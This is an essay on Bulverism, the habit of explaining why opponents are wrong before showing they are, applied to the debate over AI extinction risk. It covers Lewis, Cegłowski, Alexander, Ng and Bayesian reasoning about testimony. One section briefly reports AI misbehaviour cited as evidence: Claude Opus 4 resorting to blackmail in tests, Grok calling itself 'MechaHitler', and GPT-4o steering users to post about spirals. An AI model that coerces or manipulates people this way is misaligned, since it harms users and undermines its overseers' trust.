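# Bulverism and AI risk: the rationalist case for judging the arguments, not the people who make them

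## What is Bulverism, and why are critics of AI risk accused of it?

Bulverism is the practice of assuming that someone is wrong and explaining how they came to be wrong, without first showing that they are. The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word in 1941 for a habit he kept meeting in arguments about religion, politics and philosophy. Many critics of the view that AI could end in catastrophe say that people hold it because they want a religion, are anxious by nature, or profit from fear. Defenders of the view call this Bulverism because such explanations, even if accurate, do not show whether AI is dangerous.

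In this report, "AI risk" means the disputed view that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley hold its most extreme form. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies grow AI systems instead of building them. A company trains a model on huge amounts of text until it learns to predict the next word. They say nobody understands exactly how the resulting numbers solve problems, so nobody knows how to control a system smarter than all of humanity. Yudkowsky has put the odds of disaster at 99.5 percent. Most researchers who worry are far less sure. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction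 or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes Astral Codex Ten, is the best-known essayist among the rationalists, a community of writers and readers that grew up around those blogs and LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky co-founded. According to Arc magazine, the forum exists to understand and counteract cognitive biases, the systematic errors of human judgement, and its founding texts are Yudkowsky's essays on the subject, the "Sequences". Because rationalists study bias as a hobby, they have strong views on when a bias may count against a belief, and they know many biases they could attribute to their opponents.

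The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported Coxon's complaint that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure it operates under, not that it was fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. In it Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," a line quoted by Solnit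 (2026) in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. Some people called it one anyway, and within eight days essayists had published several fuller explanations of why anyone would believe Coxon's warning.

### Need, temperament and interest

The explanations appeal to three sorts of cause. One is need: the belief gives its holders what a religion gives the faithful. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (6 May 2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres contends that AI "doomers" and the "accelerationists" who want to speed AI up belong to a single futuristic faith. That only classifies the belief; a psychological explanation must also say what the faith does for the believer. Another writer for Religion News Service offers one, saying that talk of the end times can reassure believers because it affirms God's power and puts them on God's side. After Coxon's resignation,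 the software engineer Ian Duncan wrote in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) of the "salvation stories" that the rationalist community had incubated.

Some critics explain concern about AI risk by temperament, pointing to anxiety, trauma or pessimism. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, published on 15 September, Nathan Hamiel (2026) called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and said Coxon was breathing the psychosis factory's fumes. He argues that people who watch films about murderous robots come to think the scenario likely, then live in bubbles that supply them with more of it. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the blogger daveshap argues that threats hold an audience because our ancestors did better to remember a tiger than a windfall of fruit. On this account, Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark mistook their audience's attention for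 proof that they were right. Daveshap's explanation ends up relying mostly on fame and income, which are matters of self-interest rather than temperament.

Interest means money, attention, or regulation that hurts rivals. The fullest list comes from Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter that opened the Halloween issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch, on 30 October 2024. According to Ng, companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who give their models away. He says some entrepreneurs have used the danger to excite investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a great deal. In his account, alarm also attracts attention, lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours, and brings customers to firms that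 help others comply with new rules. Ng adds that sincere people can drift into alarm when they are praised for a mild warning, make a stronger one, and then feel bound to stay consistent.

The September wave relied heavily on this sort of cause. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour interpreted the insiders' warnings as a way of claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) makes a similar-sounding complaint, that the warnings draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons, but this is a claim about their effect rather than the motives behind them. A warning could have that effect even if it were true or issued from the purest motives.

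### Lewis's essay

Lewis's two examples, as FEE recounts them, come from the followers of Freud and Marx. If you tell a Freudian that Elizabeth I was a great queen, they will reply that her admirers all have a mother-complex. If you tell a Marxist that economic freedom is a good thing, they will ask which class you belong to. Both replies are about the speaker and don't address whether the claim is true.

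A short version of Lewis's essay appeared in the magazine *Time and Tide* on 29 March 1941. He read a longer one on 7 February 1944 to the Oxford Socratic Club, where he and Stella Aldwinckle hosted debates between Christians and atheists (The Wade Center Podcast, 2022), and the club's *Socratic Digest* printed it that June. (The dates come from a reader's bibliographical note beneath A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017).) Lewis named Bulverism after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his parents argue. His father says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that refutation is "no necessary part of argument" and that one need only assume the opponent is wrong and explain why they made the error.

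Lewis deliberately gave the father a true claim. In a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, the two shorter sides add up to 7, which is more than the third side's 5. The same holds for every triangle, because a straight line is the shortest path between two corners. The mother is therefore explaining an error he did not make. She could have given the same reply if he had claimed the opposite, which suggests that it has no bearing on whether his claim is true.

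The bank-balance example shows what she should have done. In the passage that Futility Closet reprints, Lewis supposes that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance, and that someone else wants to know whether this is wishful thinking. They have to work through the sum, because examining his state of mind will not settle the question. If, for example, the book shows 900 pounds paid in and 400 drawn out, the balance is 500 pounds whether or not the depositor longs to be rich. If the depositor believes it is 800, redoing the sum exposes a mistake of 300 pounds, which a wish might explain. Even then, the cause may be something else, because a tired clerk with no stake in the result can also misread a figure.

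So Lewis's rule is to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". He accepts psychological explanations, such as a concealed wish, but only after someone has found an error in the reasoning.

Lewis also argued against people who think that motives taint all reasoning, in a dialogue from his earlier book *The Pilgrim's Regress*, which the C.S. Lewis Institute quotes. If such people say that no reasoning is valid, they must reject their own theory, since they reached it by reasoning. If they say that some reasoning is valid, they must examine the other side's arguments on their merits, because those may be among the valid ones. In the essay on Bulver, Lewis makes the point in terms of causes and reasons. Every belief has causes, and a reason is a special kind of cause, but the Bulverist grants reasons to one side and only other causes to the other. Lewis expected both sides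 of any dispute to use Bulverism, and the dispute over AI is no exception. Ng's letter ends by declaring a strong attachment to open-source AI, which heavy regulation would hurt. A believer in AI risk could explain Ng's doubts by that attachment, but the explanation wouldn't show whether the doubts are correct.

Anyone who can add can check the bank book in Lewis's example in a few minutes. But there are no such records for a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet, and most people who hear the forecast cannot check the technical argument at all. They have to rely partly on who is speaking, which makes Lewis's flat statement that psychology can never settle the matter harder to defend.

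### Two neighbouring fallacies

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. Someone commits it by arguing that fear of AI must be false because it began in science fiction. This argument wrongly infers that the claim is false from its origin, whereas a Bulverist assumes the claim is false and then uses its origin to explain the error. The genetic fallacy can also favour a claim, as when people believe something merely because a famous scientist came up with it, while Bulverism only counts against one.

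A plain ad hominem is an attack on the speaker instead of the argument. An example would be "Coxon is 27, so ignore the post", which doesn't explain how Coxon came to hold the belief. Bulverism does offer such an explanation, and it doesn't require hostility. A critic can say with real sympathy that frightened people have suffered and are projecting their suffering onto machines, and still skip the question of whether the machines are dangerous.

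It is reasonable to ask about a speaker's honesty and position when a claim rests on their word. *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) opens with a section headed "A reference check is not an ad hominem", which is correct for such claims. Coxon's post contained some of them, including that senior researchers play down their fear in the press and express it in private. Outsiders cannot check that for themselves, so Coxon's honesty and position matter. They matter much less to whether a superintelligent system would be controllable, because Yudkowsky, Soares and others have published arguments on that question that anyone can attack directly.

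### The missing step

Ruby Thelot, in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, provides a compact specimen. Thelot holds that the AI apocalypse is no different from those of earlier ages, and concludes from the likeness that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Set out in steps, reasoning of this kind runs:

1. People who believe in AI risk have a need, a temperament or an interest that inclines them to believe it.
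2. That inclination explains why they believe it.
3. Therefore AI risk is not a serious danger.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, just as a greedy depositor may really have 500 pounds. The argument needs another premise between the second and third lines, namely that AI risk is false or very unlikely. The conclusion would then follow from that premise alone, and the first two lines would explain a mistake that the critic had established by other means. A weaker premise, that the arguments for AI risk fail, would not quite be enough, because a claim can be true even when its advocates argue for it badly. But if the critic had shown that the arguments fail, Lewis's rule would permit asking why intelligent people accept them.

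Anyone who accuses a critic of Bulverism has to show that the critic treats a claim as false without giving an adequate reason. It is not enough to show that the critic offered a psychological explanation. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Nick Lichtenberg (2026) attributed the spread of Coxon's post to an "availability cascade", in which people find an idea more plausible simply because they keep encountering it. Lichtenberg then noted that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. This is not Bulverism, because it explains why the post went viral without assuming that the post was wrong.

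*The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Vox journalist Sigal Samuel's essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also has a title that can mislead, because it sounds like pure Bulverism. In the essay, Samuel finds many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", applies the word "worldview" to the sceptics as well, and proposes to take each story apart and test its assumptions.

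Ng's case is harder to judge. In the 2024 letter, Ng describes the feared scenarios as based less on science than on science fiction, then turns immediately to motives, which is the order Lewis objected to. But Ng also concedes that motives are hard to guess and that arguments of substance carry the most weight. The letter links to an earlier one in The Batch (2023), in which Ng reported seeking out people who feared extinction and asking them how it could happen. Whether Ng broke the rule depends on how good the 2023 objections were, which is a question about AI. Hamiel also offers objections alongside the diagnosis, chiefly that believers never explain in detail how the killing would happen. The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended himself on similar grounds. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) discusses the charge that Pinker made personal attacks and relays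 his reply that his main contribution has been reasonable arguments that AI may not be so dangerous.

A critic can also fill the gap by adding the premise that beliefs of this kind have usually turned out false, which Thelot's comparison with earlier apocalypses hints at. The argument is then no longer Bulverism, because it gives a reason to think the claim improbable. But the new premise is a factual claim about past beliefs, so the critic must show both that those beliefs were usually false and that the belief in AI risk is of the same kind.

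## Does it count against AI risk that it resembles a religion or a failed prophecy?

Resemblance to a religion is weak evidence against AI risk, because a true warning about a superhuman machine would sound religious too. A long run of failed prophecies is a better reason for doubt, but it should only affect how sceptical a newcomer is before hearing the arguments. Critics often treat the two as one objection because so many failed prophets were religious.

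### Judging a movement from outside

Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer and essayist, made the religion charge at length in a talk to a web conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. The text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". It attacks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, which argues that a machine able to redesign itself could quickly outgrow human control. Cegłowski calls this belief "Religion 2.0". In his account, it gives committed atheists the comforts of faith, because they imagine building God instead of worshipping one. The machine they imagine knows everything, can do anything, and is either benevolent or the Devil. He says believers ask for money and insist that everyone must act now. He also counts four ways the belief offers immortality, including medical nanomachines and uploading scanned brains.

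Cegłowski argues that you can judge a movement without first refuting its arguments. Suppose visitors in funny robes come to your door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the "inside view", you examine their arguments, and after an hour you may be unable to answer them. If you take the "outside view", you notice the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that you have met a cult. Cegłowski distrusts the inside view partly because he is easy to persuade. When he lived in Vermont, he would listen to a radio show about UFOs while driving home at night, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that he was about to be abducted. He also cites an essay by Alexander, who as a young man believed each crank history he read, and then each rebuttal. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he could not trust his judgement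 of them.

This is a much better defence than Lewis's Bulver could have offered. People who find false arguments as convincing as true ones learn little from their own conviction, so they have to rely on something else. But the robes are evidence only because other groups of that sort have made prophecies that failed. Several of Cegłowski's outside arguments have no such record to support them. He presents them as arguments about what the obsession with AI does to his industry, such as encouraging rich men to think they are Batman, but a true belief could have that effect too.

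Before turning to the outside view, Cegłowski gives eleven arguments of substance, which is the order that Lewis's rule requires. One is that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, so a great advantage in intelligence need not bring control over a lesser mind. Another is that the AI of 2016 improved when engineers fed it more data, and had no part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. A third, which if anything supports the people he is criticising, is that people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they are unlikely to give a machine reliable ethics at the first attempt.

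In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk again and quoted its description of AI risk as "string theory for computer programmers", interesting but impossible to test by experiment. It left out Cegłowski's qualification, "given our current technology", which matters because by 2025 both sides were arguing about how real AI systems behaved in tests.

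Cegłowski begins the talk with an example from Los Alamos. In 1945 someone there asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists calculated whether the nitrogen reaction could sustain itself and decided that the margin of safety was satisfactory. The idea resembled the apocalypse in Revelation, but that had no bearing on the answer, so nobody could have settled the question from outside. Cegłowski says the physicists could trust their calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can yet do the same for AI, because we understand the mind so poorly that he compares our knowledge of it to alchemy. This makes the outside view more tempting.

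*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more modest claim. The student is 95 percent sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious stories and that this should lower their credibility somewhat, but is unsure by how much. The student takes the parallel from Robert Geraci, who has written on religion and AI. Early Jewish and Christian believers expected God to end history and give them glorified bodies, and some AI enthusiasts expect to upload their minds into a virtual paradise.

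The student then argues that predictions of the end of the world have a poor record, so anyone who makes a new one must show how it differs from the others and why that makes it credible. Climate scientists pass this test because their predictions have held up. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 roughly matched the observed rate. AI researchers fail because they have repeatedly promised too much. A British report of 1973 described widespread disappointment with 25 years of work, and a Japanese project that began in 1981 and cost the government $850 million ended in 1992 "with a whimper".

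The essay follows Lewis's order with these older forecasts. The student first shows that they were wrong, then explains the errors by the influence of religious stories. But the researchers' mistake was to promise capable machines too soon, not to predict a catastrophe that failed to arrive. Their record is a poor reason to think that a very capable machine would be safe, though it is a good reason to distrust predicted dates. The examples also stop in 1992, long before the systems that prompt today's warnings.

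The size of the discount matters too, because the student wants effective altruists to put climate change ahead of AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the essay criticises, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10 percent for AI and about 0.1 percent for climate change. If Ord's climate figure is right, the religious parallel would have to justify cutting his AI figure more than a hundredfold to make AI the smaller risk. The student does not claim to know that so large a cut is justified, and says that AI remains a real risk.

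### What the word "religion" adds

Alexander answered the general form of the charge in *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015). The programmer Eric Raymond had called environmentalism a religion, with sins (driving gas-guzzlers), taboos (genetically modified food) and a weekly ritual (recycling). Alexander had seen others call transhumanism, capitalism, Apple and the operating system UNIX religions, so he tried the same comparison on the least religious things he could think of. He described medicine as having priests in white robes, a scripture in the standard textbook, and heretics who practise alternative medicine. He found similar parallels even for the habit of not stepping in front of buses, which has a commandment, a ritual of looking both ways, and crossing guards for priests.

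Alexander then lists the steps for calling a movement a religion. You call its well-known figures gurus, its books scriptures, and its members' worries about the world getting worse an eschatology, a doctrine of the last days. The final step matters most for AI risk. If you disagree with the movement, you have already decided that the evidence is against it, so you conclude that its members must believe on "faith". This step is Bulverism, although Alexander does not use Lewis's word here.

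Alexander thinks this reply goes "just a little too far", because some movements are more like religions than others. He can imagine a wedding speaker saying a shared passion for social justice unites the couple, but not a shared passion for abortion rights. Some environmentalists draw nearly all their friends and art from the movement, and he doubts many supporters of gun control do. He would call this culture instead of religion, though he points out that the two are hard to separate in Shinto or Hinduism. Yudkowsky had written that every cause wants to be a cult, but Alexander would say it tends to become a community, with its own values, rules and heroes, and a habit of shunning people who don't fit in.

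Alexander concedes that members of such communities take evidence against a core belief as an attack on who they are, and so may stop thinking clearly, much as religious fanatics do. He is writing about environmentalism and social justice, but the concession also applies to the rationalists, who have a forum, founding texts and a social circle of their own. He objects only to the word "religion", because it also suggests that the members rely on magical thinking and blind faith. He prefers "movement" or "belief-based community".

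Alexander regards this use of the word as a case of what he calls the Worst Argument In The World, which means putting something in a category people dislike and transferring the dislike to it, even though it lacks the features that made them dislike the category. His main example is a proposed statue of Martin Luther King Jr., to which an opponent objects that King was a criminal. This is true, since King knowingly broke a law against peaceful protest. But people dislike criminals because the typical one is greedy and preys on the innocent, and neither was true of King. Admirers who insist that King was no criminal make a mistake, because they will lose an argument about the word. They would do better to accept it and ask what was wrong with King's kind of crime.

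The bus example works well against loose comparisons, because almost anything has gurus and rituals. It works less well against Cegłowski, who makes more specific comparisons, such as the promise of immortality and the belief in an omnipotent being, that don't apply to road safety. The better answer to him is that these features come from the subject. An accurate description of a machine far more capable than all of humanity would sound like a description of a god whether or not engineers could build one, so the resemblance is weak evidence about whether they can.

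One LessWrong commenter sees real psychological and social similarities between religions and the AI risk movement, and sometimes calls the movement a "robot cult", but says that the nature of the group is a separate question from whether AI could cause extinction. When a critic also raised the movement's funding, the commenter replied that people can spend vast sums on spreading true ideas or false ones. Whether or not a critic calls the movement a religion, they could follow the advice about King and ask whether its belief lacks evidence, which is the fault the word suggests.

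### A complaint about evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask this question in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world. In reply, they examine Yudkowsky and Soares's book and complain that it offers parables where a reader would expect evidence. In the chapter arguing that AI will have alien goals, Barnett and colleagues count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two extraterrestrials and over 1,400 about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems.

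They call the book's method "more theology than science". They use "theology" to mean untestable theories about ideal, all-powerful beings, supported by allegories and long chains of abstract reasoning. Belief in a flat Earth is false but not theological in this sense, because it starts from a misinterpreted observation. They also say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders. Alexander's objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to them, since they use the word for a particular fault that a reader can look for in the book. Their further claim that the conclusion is "eschatological" is weaker, because a correct forecast of extinction would be eschatological too.

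The book's online appendix does list misbehaviour by real systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect this if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings, that such episodes are rare, and that the millions of people who use AI every day hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. These are proper object-level arguments, but they are in tension with the essay's title, because a theory is not unfalsifiable if observations can count against it. Barnett and colleagues would say the fault lies in how Yudkowsky and Soares respond, because they insist after every surprise that their theory had allowed for it.

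*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong writer S.K., responds to the essay paragraph by paragraph. S.K. offers a stranger example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be any comfort, given what people did under the Nazis. On the absence of AI plots to take over the world, S.K. points out that no existing model could succeed, so a model would gain nothing by trying. That is a fair answer, because if weak systems would behave well whether or not their goals were alien, their good behaviour is not evidence either way. But believers then need some other observation that would be evidence, and the spirals would be more persuasive if someone had predicted them.

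A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay objects to the demand for experiments, arguing that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them beforehand. The physicists at Los Alamos reasoned beforehand about a fire nobody had seen, though they worked from laws they had good grounds to trust. Barnett and colleagues accept the need to reason beforehand. They ask only for a theory that has passed some test on the systems we have, not for a demonstration of an unfriendly superintelligence. So the two sides disagree about whether anyone has such a theory of how training shapes a machine's goals, and calling the argument "theology" does not help settle that.

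### The rock that is almost always right

The other half of the charge is that predictions of doom usually fail. On 8 February 2022 Alexander published "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a set of parables about people who trust a rule of thumb so completely that they stop looking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints and answers them one by one in *Rock is Strong*. In the first parable, a security guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night that turn out to be the wind. The guard learns to ignore them and is right 99.9 percent of the time. Alexander says that the shop could replace the guard with a rock labeled "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS".

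The longest parable is about an island whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Honest experts sometimes tell the queen that the lava looks odd. Others secretly consult a rock inscribed with the claim that the volcano is not erupting, and always reassure her. She punishes false alarms and promotes the people who were right. After 500 years every adviser follows the rock, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

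The queen would not notice because nearly every follower of the rock would retire after a long career without one mistake. The chance of a quiet year is 0.999, so the chance of 40 in a row is 0.999 to the 40th power, or about 96 percent. Over 500 years, the chance of at least one eruption is about 39 percent, so the island was only somewhat unlucky.

Alexander's main worry is false consensus. Suppose you know the rule and put the chance of safety at 99.9 percent. You then ask several experts, who say they have looked into the matter and found no danger, and you move to 99.999 percent. Your odds in favour of safety have risen about a hundredfold, from 999 to 1 to 99,999 to 1. That would be right only if the experts were about a hundred times more likely to reassure you when there is no danger than when there is. If they are just repeating the rule, they would reassure you in both cases, so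 you should have stayed at 99.9 percent.

Alexander's post mentions neither AI nor Bulverism, although one of its rules is that a given threat won't destroy the world. It doesn't show that AI is an exception to that rule. Anyone who predicts an eruption every year could tell the same story and would still be wrong 999 times in 1,000. Alexander criticizes experts who claim to have examined a danger when they have only applied the rule. His criticism doesn't apply to someone who says openly that such predictions usually fail and uses that as a starting point.

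Mowshowitz doubts that many rules are this reliable. In one of the parables, a sceptic debunks every strange idea and makes a single mistake, about a Covid drug. Mowshowitz calculates that the sceptic would need to have written a thousand columns to be 99.9 percent accurate, about ten years' work at two a week. He is not sure that such a writer would reach even 90 percent. He also puts more of the blame on the queen, who got reassurance because she rewarded it.

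He partly disagrees with Alexander about the false consensus. He thinks readers should notice that experts tend to repeat a well-known rule, and so should hardly change their minds when the experts agree with it. But if the rule is right only 90 percent of the time, readers do learn something from the agreement, because the experts are confirming that the case is of the kind the rule covers. Whether AI is such a case is what people dispute.

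Mowshowitz also separates how likely a disaster is from whether to act on a warning. If a hurricane warning has only a 2 percent chance of coming true, a port may do better to let its ships sail. He says the calculation looks very different if the "hurricane" is an unsafe AI that kills everyone. Cegłowski had already objected to this kind of reasoning, which he calls a parlour trick of multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. His objection is weaker against the many researchers who put the chance at 10 percent or more. The stakes affect how much caution a given probability justifies, but they don't change the probability itself.

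### Which predictions belong in the class?

Some critics treat a single failed prediction as a track record. According to *The doomers were right*, an October 2025 essay, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Alexander had attacked this comparison in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He says that one false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. A critic who looks for a false alarm is bound to find one. Alexander adds that the coffee alarm was not even false, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

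Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often tells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed the story, but it shows only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible. To get a useful rule from such cases, one would have to show whether people more often worry too much, as they did about video games, or too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander thinks that nobody has counted, and that doing so may be impossible in principle.

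A count of failed prophecies would also depend on which predictions it included. Warnings of mass death have sometimes come true, and Alexander names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Predictions of human extinction have all failed, but as *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* points out, nobody could look back on one that succeeded. Survivors would see only failures, whether such predictions were baseless or merely early. This excuse covers only part of AI risk, because people could live through a permanent loss of power to machines and write about it afterwards, and no such loss has happened yet. Believers can reply that nobody in earlier centuries could have built such a machine, so the absence of past cases is little evidence about the next one. But failed prophets have often said that their own case was different, and a believer in AI risk who says so has to support the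 claim with facts about AI.

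## When is a believer's psychology evidence about the belief?

A believer's psychology matters when you are relying on their word. If they would have come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence about the danger, and your view should return to what it was before you heard from them. Their psychology is no reason to think AI is safe, and it has almost no bearing on an argument you have checked for yourself. But few people can check the technical arguments about AI, so for most people the psychology of believers still matters.

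### Alexander's case against bias arguments

In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Alexander himself thinks bias arguments usually do more harm than good. He means arguments that people probably believe something only because of a bias, so everyone else should ignore them. His examples come mainly from politics.

One reason is that you can find a bias on either side of any question. A liberal could accuse Alexander of leaning conservative because he is a well-off straight white man, and a conservative could accuse him of leaning liberal because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. You can even invent a bias. Saying that people oppose a moon colony out of "Luddite-ism" may only repeat that they oppose it. It is just as easy with AI, where a critic can say that believers have watched too many robot films, and a believer can say that critics cannot bear to think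 about death.

People also notice the biases that hurt their own side and overlook the ones that help it. In a study Alexander describes, experimenters showed partisans on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict a video about it that was meant to be neutral. Each side said the video favoured the other.

His third objection is that it's often unclear whose bias should count. If a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more at stake but may also know more about teaching. If King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be perverse to discount the Jew's opinion because he has a stake in the answer. Alexander knows of no clear principle for when to trust the more affected person less and when to trust them more, and he expects people to pick whichever suits their side. The same difficulty applies to researchers at AI companies,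 who know the systems best but also have careers and fortunes that depend on them.

Finally, a person accused of bias can't act on the accusation. When someone asks Alexander whether he holds an opinion only because he grew up in a liberal Jewish environment, he looks for signs of this, finds that the opinion still seems right, and doesn't know what else to do. He already knew about his upbringing and had presumably allowed for it.

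Alexander still accepts bias arguments in several cases. You may tell someone that a drug's maker paid for the study showing that it works, because they may not know. You may point to a bias that you can measure, for instance if 90 percent of social scientists were registered Democrats. It also helps to name a less biased source, such as laboratories that drug companies don't fund, because people who are only told to stop trusting economists have nobody left to ask. In private, he would take seriously a suggestion that he was biased if it came from a well-meaning friend who understood all the objections to bias arguments.

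He thinks bias arguments are most valuable when you apply them to yourself, because you know your own history and are less likely to make up charges. He suspects he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty to him. To correct for this without pretending to change his mind, he reads more communist books and looks for the best communist arguments he can find.

A year earlier, in *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018), Alexander had ranked disagreements in a pyramid, with one-line "gotchas" low down and careful surveys of the evidence much higher. He put "meta-debate", or discussion of the debate itself, in a sphinx outside the pyramid. Meta-debate includes asking what biases motivate each side and whether their beliefs are a "religion". He left it off the scale because he regards it as an argument about a different topic, not a bad argument about the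 original one. He thinks it can be worthwhile to discuss, for example, the origins of Donald Trump's popularity, even though they don't show whether Trump is a good president. But he warns that people enjoy meta-debate so much that it will crowd out everything else.

He chose a sphinx, which guards an entrance, because meta-debate also helps people decide whom to debate. You could write a long essay on why creationists are wrong about radiocarbon dating, or you could decide that they are generally poor debating partners and not worth the time. This concedes a lot to the critics of AI risk, since Cegłowski turned away his robed visitors on much the same grounds. But creationists could use the same excuse to turn away geologists, so a refusal to hear a group should rest on evidence of how it has argued in the past, not on a guess about its members' childhoods.

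### What a believer's word is worth

Suppose you think a warning about AI has a 10 percent chance of being correct, and then you learn that a well-informed person believes it. You estimate that this person would have a 60 percent chance of believing the warning if it were correct and a 10 percent chance if it were wrong. Out of 1,000 such warnings, they would believe 60 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Since 60 of the 150 warnings they believe would be correct, your estimate should rise to 40 percent.

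Now suppose you discover that the person is so anxious that they would believe 60 percent of such warnings whether or not they were correct. They would believe 60 of the correct ones and 540 of the wrong ones. Only 60 of the 600 warnings they believed would be correct, so your estimate returns to 10 percent. The discovery has only removed a reason to believe the warning. Your estimate would fall below 10 percent only if the person were more likely to believe wrong warnings than correct ones, and anxiety doesn't usually have that effect.

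A milder bias removes only part of the evidence. If anxiety raised the person's chance of believing a wrong warning from 10 percent to 30, they would believe 270 wrong warnings along with the 60 correct ones, and your estimate that a warning they believe is correct would be about 18 percent. So a critic who says believers are anxious also has to say how much the anxiety affects what they believe.

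Philosophers have reached similar conclusions without the arithmetic. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that we sometimes infer that a belief is probably true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. A different explanation of the belief can defeat that inference, though offering one may look like the genetic fallacy. But an explanation of a belief doesn't always undermine it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, "You only fear AI because you read Bostrom" may be true, but it leaves open whether Bostrom's book gives good reasons for the fear.

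Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines when we may discount what people tell us because they are biased. One bad method is to reason that I am right, so you are wrong, and since you are clever and well informed, bias must explain your mistake. Ballantyne objects that this method, which is essentially Bulverism, would let me dismiss anyone who disagreed with me, even people who knew far more than I did.

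A better method relies on a cause of bias that you can identify without assuming that you are right. In an example Ballantyne takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a contest for young musicians and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you then learn he is Aksel's father. Whoever played better, you can discount his opinion because fathers are poor judges of their own children. But Ballantyne adds that this might not hold if the father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid such biases. You need to know that a factor tends to distort judgement and that it applies to this person, and you must not know of anything that counteracts it. Ballantyne concludes that we can meet this standard less often than we would like.

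Many rationalists would compare themselves to the trained judge, because they have spent years studying bias. But they would need to show that this had made their judgement more reliable.

### Arguments you can check

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky uses an example to explain why arguments differ from testimony. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and a listener, Arthur, reasonably gives Barry's claim a 90 percent chance of being true and Charles's 10 percent. Arthur then asks both for a full technical case with references. If the two cases are equally good, the references are correct, and Arthur understands the arguments, he should consider Barry's claim at most slightly more plausible than Charles's.

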